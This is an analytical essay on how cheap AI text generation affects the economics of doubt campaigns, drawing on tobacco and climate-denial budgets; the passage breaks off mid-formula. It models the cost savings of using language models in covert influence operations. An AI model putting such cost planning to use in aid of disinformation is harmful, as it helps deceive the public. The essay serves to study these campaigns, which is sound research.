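# How cheap text generation changes the economics of organized doubt campaigns

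## What a doubt campaign is and how its records became public

A doubt campaign is an organized, funded effort to make an established finding look unsettled, usually to delay regulation or legal liability. The best-documented example is the one American cigarette companies ran from December 1953 into the 1990s, because lawsuits later forced them to publish tens of millions of pages of internal papers. These papers show that the companies bought writing, the use of scientists' names, signs of public support, an audience, and silence about who was paying and why. Language models, the AI systems that generate text on request, have made the writing very cheap. How much this helps a campaign depends on how much of its money went to writing and whether any of the other things have also become easier to get.

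Other industries worked this way both before and after tobacco. Sugar producers set up a research foundation in 1943, and according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, the cigarette companies' own research committee hired that foundation's first scientific director in 1954. *Manufacturing Uncertainty* (Michaels and Monforton, 2005) described producers of other hazardous products using the same strategy, often while ridiculing unwelcome research as "junk science". The European Environment Agency has pointed out that sponsoring, publishing and criticizing research are all costly, so one would expect corporations to dominate such activity. If so, lower costs could change who can run a campaign as well as how much existing campaigners do.

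### The Plaza Hotel and the Frank Statement

By late 1953 studies in Britain and the United States had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the popular press had started to cover them. That December the heads of every major American cigarette company except Liggett met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, a reference page from the University of Bath, dates the meeting to 14 December, while PBS's *A Council of War* gives 15 December. The dates probably differ because, according to *Fake News*, a university teaching page, the executives met first and saw their public relations advisers the next day.

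The advisers came from Hill & Knowlton, then the most influential public relations firm in the country. In a memo of 24 December, which PBS quotes, the firm's staff described the cancer link as "a serious problem of public relations" and regretted that there was no way to "stop people from being interested in their health". John Hill, the firm's president, had given up smoking for health reasons a decade earlier. *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* (Brandt, 2007) explains what Hill advised and why. Hill distrusted advertising as a remedy because everyone knows that advertisers are self-interested. The firm rejected personal attacks on the researchers and blanket assurances that cigarettes were safe as shortsighted. It proposed to look for scientists who already doubted the link, especially critics of statistical methods and people with other theories of what caused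 cancer.

This led to the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which Hill & Knowlton ran from an office one floor below its own in the Empire State Building. The committee announced itself on 4 January 1954 with a full-page newspaper advertisement, *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* (1954). Fourteen companies and trade associations sponsored it, according to *Jan. 4, 1954 : TIRC Announced*, an archived transcript. The sponsors conceded that the doctors behind the recent mouse experiments were "of professional standing". They then attributed four points to "distinguished authorities": that research indicated many possible causes of lung cancer, that the authorities did not agree on the cause, that there was no proof smoking was one of the causes, and that the statistics could equally well point to many other aspects of modern life. They promised money for research, a respected scientist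 to direct it, and an advisory board with no interest in the cigarette business.

Only one sentence in the advertisement addressed safety directly, and the sponsors worded it as a belief. They had good reason to emphasize the absence of proof. To show that cigarettes are safe, a company would have to rule out every disease they might cause over decades of use, and a single strong study could overturn its conclusion. To maintain that the matter is still open, it needs only a few credible sceptics and an unanswered question, which science always has. New evidence does not refute that claim outright, because the company can always ask for one more study, and the request looks responsible. In a passage quoted in PR Watch's *How Hill & Knowlton Pioneered Unsound Science*, Brandt notes that sponsoring research "implied that existing studies were inadequate or flawed". The companies did not need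 to convince smokers that cigarettes were harmless, because a reason to put off quitting was enough.

The approach also put pressure on the standard of proof. Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), drew this lesson from Brandt's later history of the campaign, *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (2012). In *How the tobacco industry shaped (and continues to shape) the way scientists*, Glantz (2011) warned that people who write official health reports had let the industry's experts steer them into "ever-increasing standards of proof". Brandt's main argument is that the controversy depended on financial ties between the industry and academic scientists, and that the cigarette companies in this sense invented the modern conflict of interest.

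### Five things a campaign has to obtain

An input, in what follows, is something a campaign must obtain in order to work. Five of them matter here.

*Text* is everything the campaign writes, much of which never reaches the public. For example, Hill and Knowlton's *Informational Memorandum Regarding 1. Life Magazine Plans article On Tobacco Industry* (1963) was a confidential briefing on coming trouble: a magazine article, a radio programme, a trade union federation's plans for a drive against excessive smoking, and a senator's criticism of the American Medical Association's research programme. To write it, someone had to follow the news and pick out what mattered.

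Language models can supply the text a doubt campaign needs. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a fragment that averages about three quarters of an English word. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, usually quoting prices per million tokens, with a higher rate for the text the model produces than for the text a customer puts in. The Frank Statement runs to a little under 500 words, so a model would need 600 to 700 tokens to produce a text of that length, and a million tokens would cover roughly 1,500 of them.

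*Scientific names* are people with credentials who will speak for the campaign, sign its papers or accept its money. The Frank Statement's sponsors promised a research director "of unimpeachable integrity and national repute", and the post went to the scientist Clarence Cook Little. The industry was still recruiting such people decades later. Landman and Glantz (2009) list its known consultants and associates in a table in their paper on its response to second-hand smoke research.

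*Apparent public support* is the impression that ordinary people or independent groups share the sponsor's view. The Frank Statement contained a mild and quite open version, since tobacco growers' associations and auction warehouses signed it alongside the manufacturers. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri, 2025) describes an industry that now works increasingly through third parties and front groups, which appear independent but do not make plain which interest funds or runs them.

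*Reach* is the number of people, or decision-makers, who see the message. The committee gained reach in January 1954 by buying space in 448 newspapers.

*Secrecy* is the ability to hide the sponsor, the purpose or the inconvenient facts. Gilmore and colleagues give the example of research that the companies placed under lawyers' control to hide the findings.

### Telling a campaign from an honest dispute

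A doubt campaign differs in two ways from ordinary scientific disagreement and from a company's legitimate defense of a product under suspicion. It hides who is paying or what the payment is for, and the people behind it privately know things that contradict their public claims.

Concealed funding is the easier sign of a doubt campaign to recognize, but some campaigns disclose their funding. *From the tobacco industry's uses of science for public relations purposes* recounts that by the 1970s the industry was covertly paying social scientists to stir up controversy about the benefits of smoking. The Tobacco Industry Research Committee, by contrast, named its sponsors in the newspaper but concealed its purpose. Tobacco Tactics quotes two private assessments of the committee's work. In a 1958 document, Liggett complained that the committee's advisory board was supporting, "almost without exception",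 projects with no direct relation to smoking and lung cancer. Liggett had stayed out of the Plaza meeting and may have been glad to criticize the committee. But in 1963 the industry's own outside lawyers, Covington & Burling, likewise found that most of the research was "diffuse" and not designed to test the case against cigarettes.

The key early evidence of what tobacco companies privately knew is a set of papers from the Brown and Williamson company. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), which introduced them to medical readers, reports that the company and its affiliate British American Tobacco had recognized more than thirty years earlier that nicotine was addictive and that smoke was "biologically active", for instance carcinogenic. It also reports that lawyers steered scientists away from certain lines of research, and argues that a company with sincere doubts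 would have had no reason to fear the results. This argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because a sincere sceptic worried about lawsuits might also fear a misleading study. The internal recognition of harm is much stronger evidence because it directly shows what the companies believed.

In 1954 the claim that authorities disagreed was partly true, and many doctors had been slow to accept the link between smoking and lung cancer. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, the US government's racketeering case against the industry, Judge Kessler (2006) found that the evidence grew from 1953 but produced a consensus only with the Surgeon General's report of 1964. She nonetheless found that the companies' joint campaign of false denial began in the 1950s, because their own documents showed that they already recognized the link. Unlike the honest sceptics of the time, the companies told smokers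 something different from what they wrote to each other.

An industry that runs a doubt campaign can still make some valid criticisms. Forster, Bowden and colleagues, in *Public Relations, Science, and Tobacco Harm*, assessed the committee's review of published epidemiology between 1954 and 1964 and judged the operation "reasonably comprehensive, responsive, and unbiased". This finding does not fit well with the common picture of the committee as a pure front. It does not clear the sponsors, however, because they would have seen the growing weight of evidence from an accurate reading of the literature. Gilmore and colleagues similarly argue that studies the industry funded to draw attention to other causes of disease can be technically sound, so even the best peer review will not catch them.

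A reader without access to internal files can still check whether a critic applies the same standard to all the evidence. *Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation* examined what two tobacco companies submitted to a British government consultation on plain cigarette packs. It found that the companies judged published research against perfectionist criteria and ignored how consistent its results were, while leaving out the industry's own highly relevant research on packaging. The paper calls this technique "mimicked scientific critique". Uneven standards are a weaker sign of a doubt campaign than an internal memo that contradicts a company's public claims, because partisans with no sponsor use them too.

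### How the records came out

The first big disclosure was a leak in 1994, when an anonymous whistleblower copied a few thousand pages of confidential Brown and Williamson documents. One set went to Glantz, who passed it to the UCSF library. The company sued to get the material back and lost, and the California Supreme Court rejected its appeal, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's history. Records also came out through Congress, where Representative Henry Waxman released the Hill & Knowlton memos from December 1953.

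Litigation produced far more documents than the leak. In 1994 the attorneys general of Mississippi, Minnesota, Florida and Texas filed separate suits to recover what their states had spent treating smoking-related illness. Minnesota's case went to trial and settled in 1998, just before it would have gone to the jury, according to The Royal Gazette's *The archive that exposed Big Tobacco*. The settlement required the companies to place the millions of documents from the case in two depositories, one in Minneapolis for the American firms and one in Guildford, England, for British American Tobacco, and to keep both open to the public for ten years.

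Later in 1998 the Master Settlement Agreement settled the claims of 46 more states. It required the companies that signed to put their litigation documents on their own websites, and it closed the research committee, by then called the Council for Tobacco Research. In 2002 UCSF opened a permanent online archive of about 40 million pages with money from a foundation the agreement had created. British American Tobacco had not signed, so its papers stayed in Guildford until UCSF and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine obtained copies, which joined the archive in 2008. Kessler's 2006 ruling kept the companies publishing litigation documents until 2021.

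*Open doorway to truth*, a retrospective on the Minnesota trial, put the total released at about 70 million pages. The archive now also has sections for opioids, chemicals, drugs, food and fossil fuels. *How Does the Tobacco Industry Attempt to Influence Marketing Regulations?*, a systematic review, counted almost 800 publications based on the tobacco papers.

### What the record leaves out

The seventy million pages are an incomplete record. They come mostly from American companies, because American lawsuits produced them, with British American Tobacco as the main exception. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues, 2024) found 8,077 journal articles with at least one author from a tobacco company. The state-owned China National Tobacco Corporation had contributed to 31 per cent of them, more than any other firm. Most of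 the articles were on chemistry and similar subjects, so the figure is not evidence of a doubt campaign, but it does show that much of the industry's science lies outside the files that American courts opened.

The record is also mostly about tobacco and companies that were sued. Campaigns that never ended up in court, or were too small to be worth suing over, have left little evidence. Comparative research has the same limitation. *The science of spin*, a study of tactics across five doubt campaigns, chose its cases because they were already well documented and avoided companies with litigation under way. Patterns that recur in such samples may be typical of doubt campaigns in general, or only of those that were exposed.

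Even in the tobacco records, the gaps are unlikely to be random. Kessler found that the companies "destroyed documents", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*, and they probably did not choose the most innocent ones. The companies also prepared the index records that researchers search by, according to *Legacy Tobacco Documents Library*. Nearly all the material predates language models, so it can show what campaigns needed and paid for, but researchers have to infer from that what cheaper text would have changed.

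The last difficulty is working out what campaigns cost. Many of the surviving figures come from proposals and plans, which record what a public relations firm or a department hoped to do, and some of those plans were never carried out. In one strategy memo from a fight with the US Environmental Protection Agency, the writer urged a lawsuit against the agency while admitting that the idea had already been rejected more than once. Totals that the industry itself announced may be inflated, because the companies publicized their research spending as proof of good faith and so had an incentive to make it look large. Invoices, accounts and court findings are better evidence of cost than either plans or announced totals.

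## What past campaigns spent on staff, scientists, allies and advertising

Campaign budgets rarely have a separate line for writing. They divide the money by activity, such as media relations or coalitions, and most of those activities combine writing with meetings, travel, printing or air time. Finding the text share, the fraction of a campaign's total cost spent on producing words, requires splitting up those lines. Four sets of figures are detailed enough for this. Two are for outside help that the American cigarette companies' trade body hired in 1987 and planned for 1992. The other two are budgets for campaigns against climate science, one that electric utilities tested in 1991 and one that oil companies and their allies drafted in 1998.

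### The Tobacco Institute's staff and contractors

Cigarette companies founded the Tobacco Institute in 1958 to put their case to the public and to government. Each company paid according to its share of the US cigarette market (TobaccoTactics, *Tobacco Institute*). By 1986 the budget had passed $29 million, or about $87 million in 2026 prices, according to tax filings cited by the Los Angeles Times (1988). The newspaper reported a staff of 100 in Washington and several regional offices. Staff produced brochures, reports and videos, lobbied Congress and state legislatures, and sent paid experts on media tours to deny the risks of secondhand smoke. The newspaper described coalition-building as the institute's priority at the time. This often meant giving money to groups and then citing their views as independent support.

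The budget was $290,000 per employee, several times what an office worker cost in 1986, so most of the money must have gone to people and organizations outside the payroll.

TobaccoTactics' *Ogilvy Group* reproduces the terms of the Tobacco Institute's 1987 contract with the advertising and public relations agency Ogilvy & Mather. For a retainer of $45,000 a month, the agency would advise on cigarette taxes, smoking in public places and coalition building, and would support a committee that linked the industry with trade unions. The contract named three services: developing and carrying out strategy, "writing assignments as appropriate", and making and maintaining contact with chosen allied groups. The parties would negotiate anything else separately. That year the Tobacco Institute also commissioned Ogilvy & Mather to work on public concern about secondhand smoke. The agency devised advertising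 that blamed bad office air on the building, calling the problem "sick building syndrome".

The contract did not divide the $45,000 monthly fee among the three services, so any figure for writing is an estimate. The phrase "as appropriate" suggests that writing was an occasional extra. A low estimate might give it a tenth of the fee, or $4,500 a month, though that share is a judgement. A high estimate would also count strategy work as writing, because strategists mostly produce memos and plans. If the fee were split equally among the services, writing would then account for $30,000 a month. The third service, contact with allied groups, belongs under apparent public support.

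The gap between $4,500 and $30,000 comes from ambiguity about what an agency sells. A client who pays a retainer gets documents, but also the agency's judgement and contacts. Hill & Knowlton could offer all of these when it took the cigarette account in 1953. Brandt notes that its clients by then included the steel, oil and aircraft industries. A firm like that has built its contacts partly with other clients' money, and a new client pays for access to them even in months when the agency writes nothing.

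The same method works for other budget lines that mix writing with other work. The low estimate counts a tenth of each of these lines as spending on text. The high estimate counts a share equal to the proportion of the line's listed tasks that mainly produce a document. Both estimates count lines without writing as zero.

In 1992 the Tobacco Institute wanted employers to believe that the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 protected smokers. It argued that others might perceive smokers as disabled, because arguing that they really were disabled would have meant conceding addiction. *Tobacco industry attempts to frame smoking as a 'disability'* reports that the Institute planned to pay a consultant named Fox, who gave seminars on employment law, $100,000 for seminars and writing and another $100,000 for media tours and briefings. Fox took part in at least eight seminars that year. If writing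 took between a tenth and a half of the first sum and none of the second, it accounted for 5 to 25 per cent of the $200,000. The plan promoted an interpretation of a law rather than doubt about a scientific finding, so it shows only how the Tobacco Institute paid for expert help.

### What the Tobacco Institute's 1994 headings covered

The Tobacco Institute's (1993) budget for 1994 had seven headings: general administration, general coalitions, media relations, excise taxes and "social costs", support of tobacco and other organizations, professional fees (which included the cost of hiring scientists), and public smoking and scientific issues. Two of these were for allies, and none was for writing or publications.

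The names in the budget's catalogue entry at Tufts University suggest the same. The entry lists about thirty unions, fire-service bodies, coalitions, trade groups and policy institutes, including the AFL-CIO, the National Volunteer Fire Council and the Economic Policy Institute. It also lists nine outside firms, among them Ogilvy's successor agency and the lawyers Covington & Burling. Being listed does not prove that an organization took money, and thirty small grants might have cost less than one law firm. But the staff who kept the budget were evidently tracking many relationships with outside organizations.

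In November 1993 the Tobacco Institute (1993) proposed a budget for 1994 that was 60 per cent below the previous year's. The list of names filed with that version includes restaurant and grocers' associations in many states, chambers of commerce, associations of governors and county officials, and several think tanks. The institute evidently still needed to keep up with its allies despite the cuts. In December the Tobacco Institute (1993) divided its contribution to the union committee that Ogilvy & Mather had been hired to support into three categories: national organizations; state organizations and consultants; and staff, consultants and special projects.

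The Tobacco Institute's *TI-PAD Budget for ETS Related Issues. Expert Witnesses Used in 1994* (1995) concerns secondhand smoke, which the industry called environmental tobacco smoke, or ETS. According to the file's catalogue description, most of the budget went on legal fees, and the file also listed what each witness received for testifying. Legal fees are another mixed budget line, because they cover some drafting but also advice, an advocate at hearings and the confidentiality that comes with legal work. Part of the bill therefore belongs under secrecy.

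The Tobacco Institute's managers defended paying for scientists' names even when money was short. PR Watch's *Big Tobacco's Covert Witness Program* quotes a February 1989 speech in which the institute's senior vice president, Charles Powers, argued against cutting the budget for scientific witnesses. Powers said that scientists "will not buck for love" the consensus on secondhand smoke, and that the institute could not do the work itself "and be taken seriously". A tobacco and health programme at Harvard, which the industry helped to finance, received $7 million over eight years from 1972. That is $875,000 a year in 1970s money, well above Ogilvy's annual retainer of $540,000 in 1987.

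### The utilities' test campaign of 1991

The Information Council for the Environment (ICE) left the most complete budget. Its organizers wanted to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". Its president, Gale Klappa, came from the Southern Company, an electric utility, and its vice president, Frederick Palmer, came from the Western Fuels Association. According to Climate Files' *1991 Information Council for the Environment Test Denial Campaign Plan and Survey*, the Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' trade association, sponsored the project. The environmental group Ozone Action later published ICE's papers in *Distorting the Debate*.

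The plan was to test the campaign in three small cities and expand it nationally if public opinion shifted. The proposal listed costs for four possible markets, and the $510,000 total equals the combined cost for Chattanooga, Tennessee; Flagstaff, Arizona; and Fargo, North Dakota. Participating utilities would share the cost. DeSmog's *Information Council for the Environment (ICE)* gives the same total and a fundraising target of $525,000.

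The organizers chose markets that got most of their electricity from coal and had a local member on the House Energy and Commerce Committee or the Ways and Means Committee. They also wanted markets outside the country's fifty largest, because advertising there was cheaper.

The organizers budgeted $24,000 for public relations, $43,000 for opinion research and $54,000 for production in every market. Only the media budget varied, from $25,000 in Flagstaff to $47,000 in Fargo and $75,000 in Chattanooga. It rose with the size of the audience, while the writing had to be done only once.

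The media budget for the three cities was $147,000, 29 per cent of the total. It was meant to buy full-page newspaper advertisements and 1,200 gross rating points in each market. One point is a number of exposures equal to one per cent of the target audience, so 1,200 points is an average of twelve exposures per person. By May 1991 the organizer Fred Lukens expected more, and estimated that newspapers and radio together would reach 97 per cent of adults aged 25 to 54 an average of 35 times each. The Fargo schedule for one day had 28 radio spots on six stations.

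All this repetition required very little text. The newspaper schedule for each city rotated four advertisements through eleven insertions. In one, the organizers asked why Minneapolis was getting colder if the earth was getting warmer. For Bowling Green, Kentucky, which had replaced Chattanooga by then, they changed "Minneapolis" to "Kentucky". The radio schedules used seven different spots, with the climatologist Robert Balling and the broadcasters Bruce Williams and Rush Limbaugh. People who wrote in or telephoned got a packet with a letter from the climatologist Patrick Michaels, an article on Minneapolis, a reply postcard and a few other pieces. Those who returned the postcard got a second packet with two more items. The organizers planned 5,000 copies of the first packet and 2,000 of the second.

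Production was the largest line, at $162,000, or 32 per cent of the total. It covered radio, newspaper, a phone number, a brochure and postage. Three of these five items involved copywriting, so a high estimate of copywriting's share is 60 per cent, or $97,200. This is generous, because those three items also included recording, layout and printing. A low estimate of 10 per cent gives $16,200.

It is harder to judge how much of the $72,000 public relations line paid for text. The written plan describes almost entirely desk work, all of which could count as text. The work was researching, writing and preparing background materials for the media, with at least eight points to get across. But the schedules for May 1991 list ten meetings and broadcasts in three cities, including a visit to the editors of the Fargo Forum, an interview for an evening news programme and a radio talk show in Flagstaff.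 A scientist had to travel to these, and when Michaels could not do Flagstaff, the organizers needed Balling or another scientist, Sherwood Idso, to go instead. A low estimate for text of a tenth of the line, or $7,200, fits these schedules better than the written plan does.

The remaining $129,000, a quarter of the budget, paid for focus groups and two surveys of 500 interviews in each city, one before the advertising and one after. Ignoring the focus groups, the 3,000 interviews cost $43 each. In the first survey, people rated technical experts the most credible and industry sources less so. The local electric company, the source that most people felt able to rate, was in the less trusted group. The pollsters concluded that the public could take ICE for an expert technical source, which made its name useful to utilities that had reason to hide their own.

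Most of this research counts as spending on reach, because the organizers used it to choose their target audiences: "older, less-educated males" in larger households and younger women with low incomes. Some of it also tested which statements people would accept. Counting the whole budget line as text would raise the high estimate of the campaign's text share from 33 to 58 per cent, but that share is meant to measure the cost of producing words, not of interviewing people.

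The budget had no line for scientific advisers or for secrecy. Balling and Michaels sat on ICE's science advisory panel and lent their names to its letters, and any payment to them must have come from another line or from outside the budget. Secrecy also caused worry. The president of Arizona Public Service, a utility, reserved the right to distance the company from the campaign, according to a letter of 6 May 1991.

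### The oil industry's plan of 1998

Seven years later the Southern Company took part in a larger effort. In April 1998 Joe Walker of the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, sent colleagues a draft plan for public opposition to the Kyoto Protocol, the December 1997 treaty on cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Thirteen people from twelve organizations, including Exxon, Chevron, the Southern Company and several free-market groups, had drafted it in a workshop the previous week. The document leaked the same month, according to Climate Files' *1998 American Petroleum Institute Global Climate Science Communications Team Action Plan*.

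The *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (Walker, 1998) budgeted $5.9 million for three programmes. National media relations would cost $600,000, not including paid advertising. A Global Climate Science Data Center would cost $5 million over at least two years, and direct outreach to politicians, business leaders and schools would cost $300,000. The drafters expected to need only $2 million by November 1998, when governments would meet in Buenos Aires, because they were putting off much of the Data Center's cost until 1999 or later. The plan did not yet have a sponsor, and Walker hoped a "plan champion" would take it to possible funders.

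The $600,000 for media relations covered seven tasks apart from advertising. Three would mainly produce documents: an information kit for journalists, a steady stream of faxes and e-mails to science writers, and opinion columns and letters to the editor under scientists' names. The other four depended on people. The drafters wanted to recruit and train five scientists new to the debate, brief science writers in the twenty largest media markets, persuade a well-known television journalist to make a report, and hold workshops or debates in ten states. If the money were split evenly among the tasks, text would account for at most three sevenths of it, or about $257,000.

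The $5 million Data Center was to be a non-profit foundation in Washington and an alternative to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science assessment body. It too had seven functions, three of them largely desk work: keeping a database and website, watching for new scientific developments, and answering opponents' claims. The other four were cultivating sympathetic scientists, working with other scientific societies, finding openings with Congress and the media, and giving grants for advocacy. Counting each function equally, text could be as much as three sevenths of this budget line as well, about $2.1 million. The real figure was probably much lower, because the budget also had to cover the grants and research contracts, such as one for a full critique of the IPCC's work. Although the critique would itself be text, the drafters wanted scientists to stand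 behind it.

Two of the four tasks in the $300,000 outreach programme were mainly writing: information kits for officials and business leaders, and teaching materials for schools. The high estimate for writing is half the budget, or $150,000.

The staffing plan for the Data Center is better evidence of what the planners thought was scarce. They proposed to begin with professionals on loan from companies and trade associations, so some of the salaries would never appear in the budget. They listed seven kinds of experience these people should have, including knowledge of where individual senators stood, existing relationships with science writers, and the ability to recruit as many as twenty respected climate scientists to an advisory board. Writing skill was not on the list. They wanted the top post to go to an executive with easy access to chief executives.

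The eight measures of success they proposed followed the same pattern, and none counted how much the campaign had written. They included the number of members of Congress who saw the campaign's materials, the number of letters those members got from constituents, the number of talk-show appearances by dissenting scientists, and the total audience for coverage of uncertainties.

### The costs side by side

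The table below combines these lines, listing the main input first where a line covers several. Amounts in 2026 dollars are rounded and assume that US consumer prices are approximately 2.9 times their 1987 level, 2.4 times their 1991 and 1992 levels, and twice their 1998 level.

| Budget line | Original dollars | 2026 dollars | Inputs | Text, low | Text, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ICE, three cities, 1991** | | | | | |
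| Radio time and newspaper space | 147,000 | 350,000 | Reach | 0 | 0 |
| Public relations | 72,000 | 170,000 | Reach, text, scientific names | 7,200 | 72,000 |
| Surveys and focus groups | 129,000 | 310,000 | Reach | 0 | 0 |
| Production, phone number and postage | 162,000 | 390,000 | Reach, text | 16,200 | 97,200 |
| *Total* | *510,000* | *1.2 million* | | *23,400 (5%)* | *169,200 (33%)* |
| **Oil industry plan, 1998** | | | | | |
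| Media relations | 600,000 | 1.2 million | Reach, text, scientific names, apparent public support | 60,000 | 257,000 |
| Data Center | 5 million | 10 million | Scientific names, text, reach | 500,000 | 2.14 million |
| Direct outreach | 300,000 | 600,000 | Reach, text | 30,000 | 150,000 |
| *Total without advertising* | *5.9 million* | *11.8 million* | | *590,000 (10%)* | *2.55 million (43%)* |
| **Tobacco Institute contractors** | | | | | |
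| Ogilvy & Mather retainer, 1987, one year | 540,000 | 1.6 million | Apparent public support, text | 54,000 (10%) | 360,000 (67%) |
| Fox, seminars and writing, 1992 | 100,000 | 240,000 | Reach, text | 10,000 (10%) | 50,000 (50%) |
| Fox, media tours and briefings, 1992 | 100,000 | 240,000 | Reach | 0 | 0 |

Ogilvy's 67 per cent is the highest share in the table, but it applies to a single contract. The annual retainer was under 2 per cent of what the Tobacco Institute spent in 1986, and the contract did not cover the cost of placing advertisements. Only the two climate budgets cover whole campaigns.

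The oil industry's figures also need adjusting, because the drafters had not yet decided whether to advertise and did not include a cost for it. If advertising space had taken 29 per cent of the total, as it did for ICE, the budget would have been about $8.3 million. Text would then have accounted for between 7 and 31 per cent of the budget, close to the range for ICE.

### A range for the text share

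On these figures, text accounted for between about 5 per cent and a third of a campaign's cost. That is $23,000 to $169,000 for ICE (roughly $56,000 to $410,000 in 2026 dollars) and $590,000 to $2.55 million for the larger oil industry plan (about $1.2 million to $5.1 million in 2026 dollars).

The true figure is probably in the lower half of the range. The high estimates treat every task that ends in a document as pure writing, although someone also had to print the brochure and record the radio spot. If half of ICE's public relations money and a quarter of its production money went to text, which is still a fairly generous assumption, text's share would be about 15 per cent.

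An estimate based on the amount of text ICE used is even lower. The four newspaper pages, seven radio spots, mailed items and briefing notes probably came to no more than about ten thousand words. At a dollar a word, they would have cost $10,000, or 2 per cent of the budget. Drafts, revisions and comments from lawyers or sponsors would add to this, so 5 per cent is a more reasonable floor.

Text's share of the budget also depends on the size of the campaign. ICE's organizers chose small cities to keep advertising cheap, so text took a larger share of their budget than it would have in a national campaign. If they had spent four times as much on radio time and newspaper space and the same on everything else, the high estimate of text's share would have fallen from 33 to 18 per cent. The share would be higher in a campaign that reached its audience without paying for it. Without media spending,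 ICE's text share would have been between 6 and 47 per cent.

Two budgets are weak evidence for a general figure. Both come from American campaigns against climate science in the 1990s, and both record what the organizers planned to spend. ICE did run its advertisements, but it switched from Chattanooga to Bowling Green, so its final accounts must have differed from the proposal. The oil industry's plan was a draft that still needed funding. Its costs leave out staff on loan, and including them could raise or lower the share, depending on how much of their time they spent writing.

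The tobacco papers give some independent support for a low share, since the Tobacco Institute's budget headings and the names filed with them mostly concern allies, lawyers, scientists and lobbying. *The science of spin*, which compares five campaigns, also gives limited support. All five recruited reputable people and attacked the design of unwelcome studies, and such attacks take both writing and someone credible to sign it. The comparison recorded each campaign's tactics but not their costs, so it supports the mix of inputs but not the percentages. The range of 5 to 33 per cent is best read as an estimate for campaigns that paid professionals and bought advertising before the internet became their main channel.

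## How to calculate what cheaper text saves

If a campaign spends a tenth of its budget on writing, free text can save it at most that tenth. The value of that saving depends mainly on whether extra text can replace the scientists, allies and advertising that take up the rest of the budget.

### When text cannot replace anything else

Take a campaign that costs $100, of which $10 goes on text. Its text share, s, is 0.10. Now let the price of text fall by a factor k of 1,000. The same text costs one cent, everything else still costs $90, and the total is $90.01. If the campaign needs its inputs in fixed proportions, the sponsor can use the saving only to buy more of everything in the old mix. The original $100 therefore buys 100/90.01, or 1.11, times as much campaign. The general formula is:

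1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

The term 1 − s is the cost of the other inputs, and s/k is the remaining cost of text. Engineers know this result as Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a computation cannot save more time than that part originally took.

Most of the gain comes from the first tenfold fall in the price of text, which gives a multiple of 1.10. A thousandfold fall gives 1.11, and free text gives barely more. The share of the budget spent on text matters far more than the size of the price fall. In the archival budgets, that share ranges from about 5 per cent to a third, which gives multiples of 1.05 to 1.49 when k is 1,000.

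For ICE, the utilities' test campaign, the low estimate for text was $23,400. Saving that much would have paid for almost all of the advertising planned for Flagstaff, the cheapest of the three cities. Saving the high estimate, $169,200, would have more than paid for the advertising in all three.

### When text can replace other inputs

Campaigners often have some choice about the mix of text and other inputs. An organizer who cannot afford radio time might send more letters, and one without a professor might publish a longer pamphlet with more references. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If text becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to the other inputs, a sponsor who spends sensibly raises the ratio of text to other inputs by σ per cent. If σ is zero, the mix never changes. If σ is one, the sponsor keeps spending the same share of the budget on text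 and gets k times as much of it. If σ is above one, the sponsor moves money from the other inputs to text.

If σ is the same at every price, the multiple becomes:

((1 − s) + s × k^(σ − 1))^(1/(σ − 1))

When σ is zero, this is the earlier formula. When σ is two, it reduces to (1 − s) + s × k. When σ is exactly one, the exponent involves dividing by zero, but the formula approaches k^s as σ approaches one. The table gives the results for a thousandfold fall in the price of text.

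| Elasticity of substitution | Text share 5% | Text share 10% | Text share 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.49 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 2.16 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 9.77 |
| 2 | 51 | 101 | 331 |

For a text share of 10 per cent, the campaign could become anywhere from slightly bigger to a hundred times bigger, and the elasticity matters more to the result than anything else in the calculation. An elasticity below one limits how big the campaign can get, however far the price of text falls, while an elasticity above one sets no limit.

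With a text share of 10 per cent and an elasticity of one, ICE would have kept its radio time, surveys and public relations unchanged and used a thousand times as much text, about ten million words instead of ten thousand, for twice the effect. With an elasticity of two, it would have spent 99 per cent of its $510,000 on text and about $4,500 on everything else. The figure of 101 is right only if a campaign with almost no air time, no surveys and hardly any scientists could work a hundred times as well as the original through text alone.

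The archives contain only indirect evidence of the elasticity. ICE's organizers ran the same four newspaper advertisements over and over. Writing another forty would have cost little compared with the space to print them, but the organizers evidently saw no point in it. This suggests an elasticity well below one for campaigns that relied on newspapers and radio. It is weaker evidence about online campaigns, where a sponsor can send a different message to every reader.

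A single elasticity is also a simplification, because text may replace some inputs and not others. Suppose a campaign spends 10 per cent of its budget on text and 20 per cent on organizing public support, and that generated letters could fully replace the organizing. Text could then save up to 30 per cent of the budget, and the multiple would be 1.43. For real campaigns, identifying which budget lines text can replace, and how large they are, is therefore more useful than looking for one elasticity.

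### Musser's model of what a written post costs

So far k has been an assumption. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, offers a better-founded figure. Its cost model is used to work out when a language model would save money for an influence operation, meaning a covert effort to sway opinion, often by a government and through fake social media accounts.

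If a person earns w dollars an hour and writes L posts an hour, each post costs w/L dollars. Musser used press reports and job advertisements for Russian operations, which gave wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. At those rates, a post written by a person costs between 6 cents and $1.91, and 44 cents on average.

With a language model, the person reviews drafts instead of writing them. Three more variables come in:

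- α is how many times faster the person can get and review a draft than write one. Musser used a range of 2 to 10, based on studies of programmers who work with AI assistants.
- p is the fraction of drafts that are usable after, at most, a light edit.
- IC is the cost of running the model for one post, between 0.06 and 2.4 cents.

Each draft costs w/(αL) + IC, and it takes 1/p drafts on average to get a usable one. The model is therefore worth using when:

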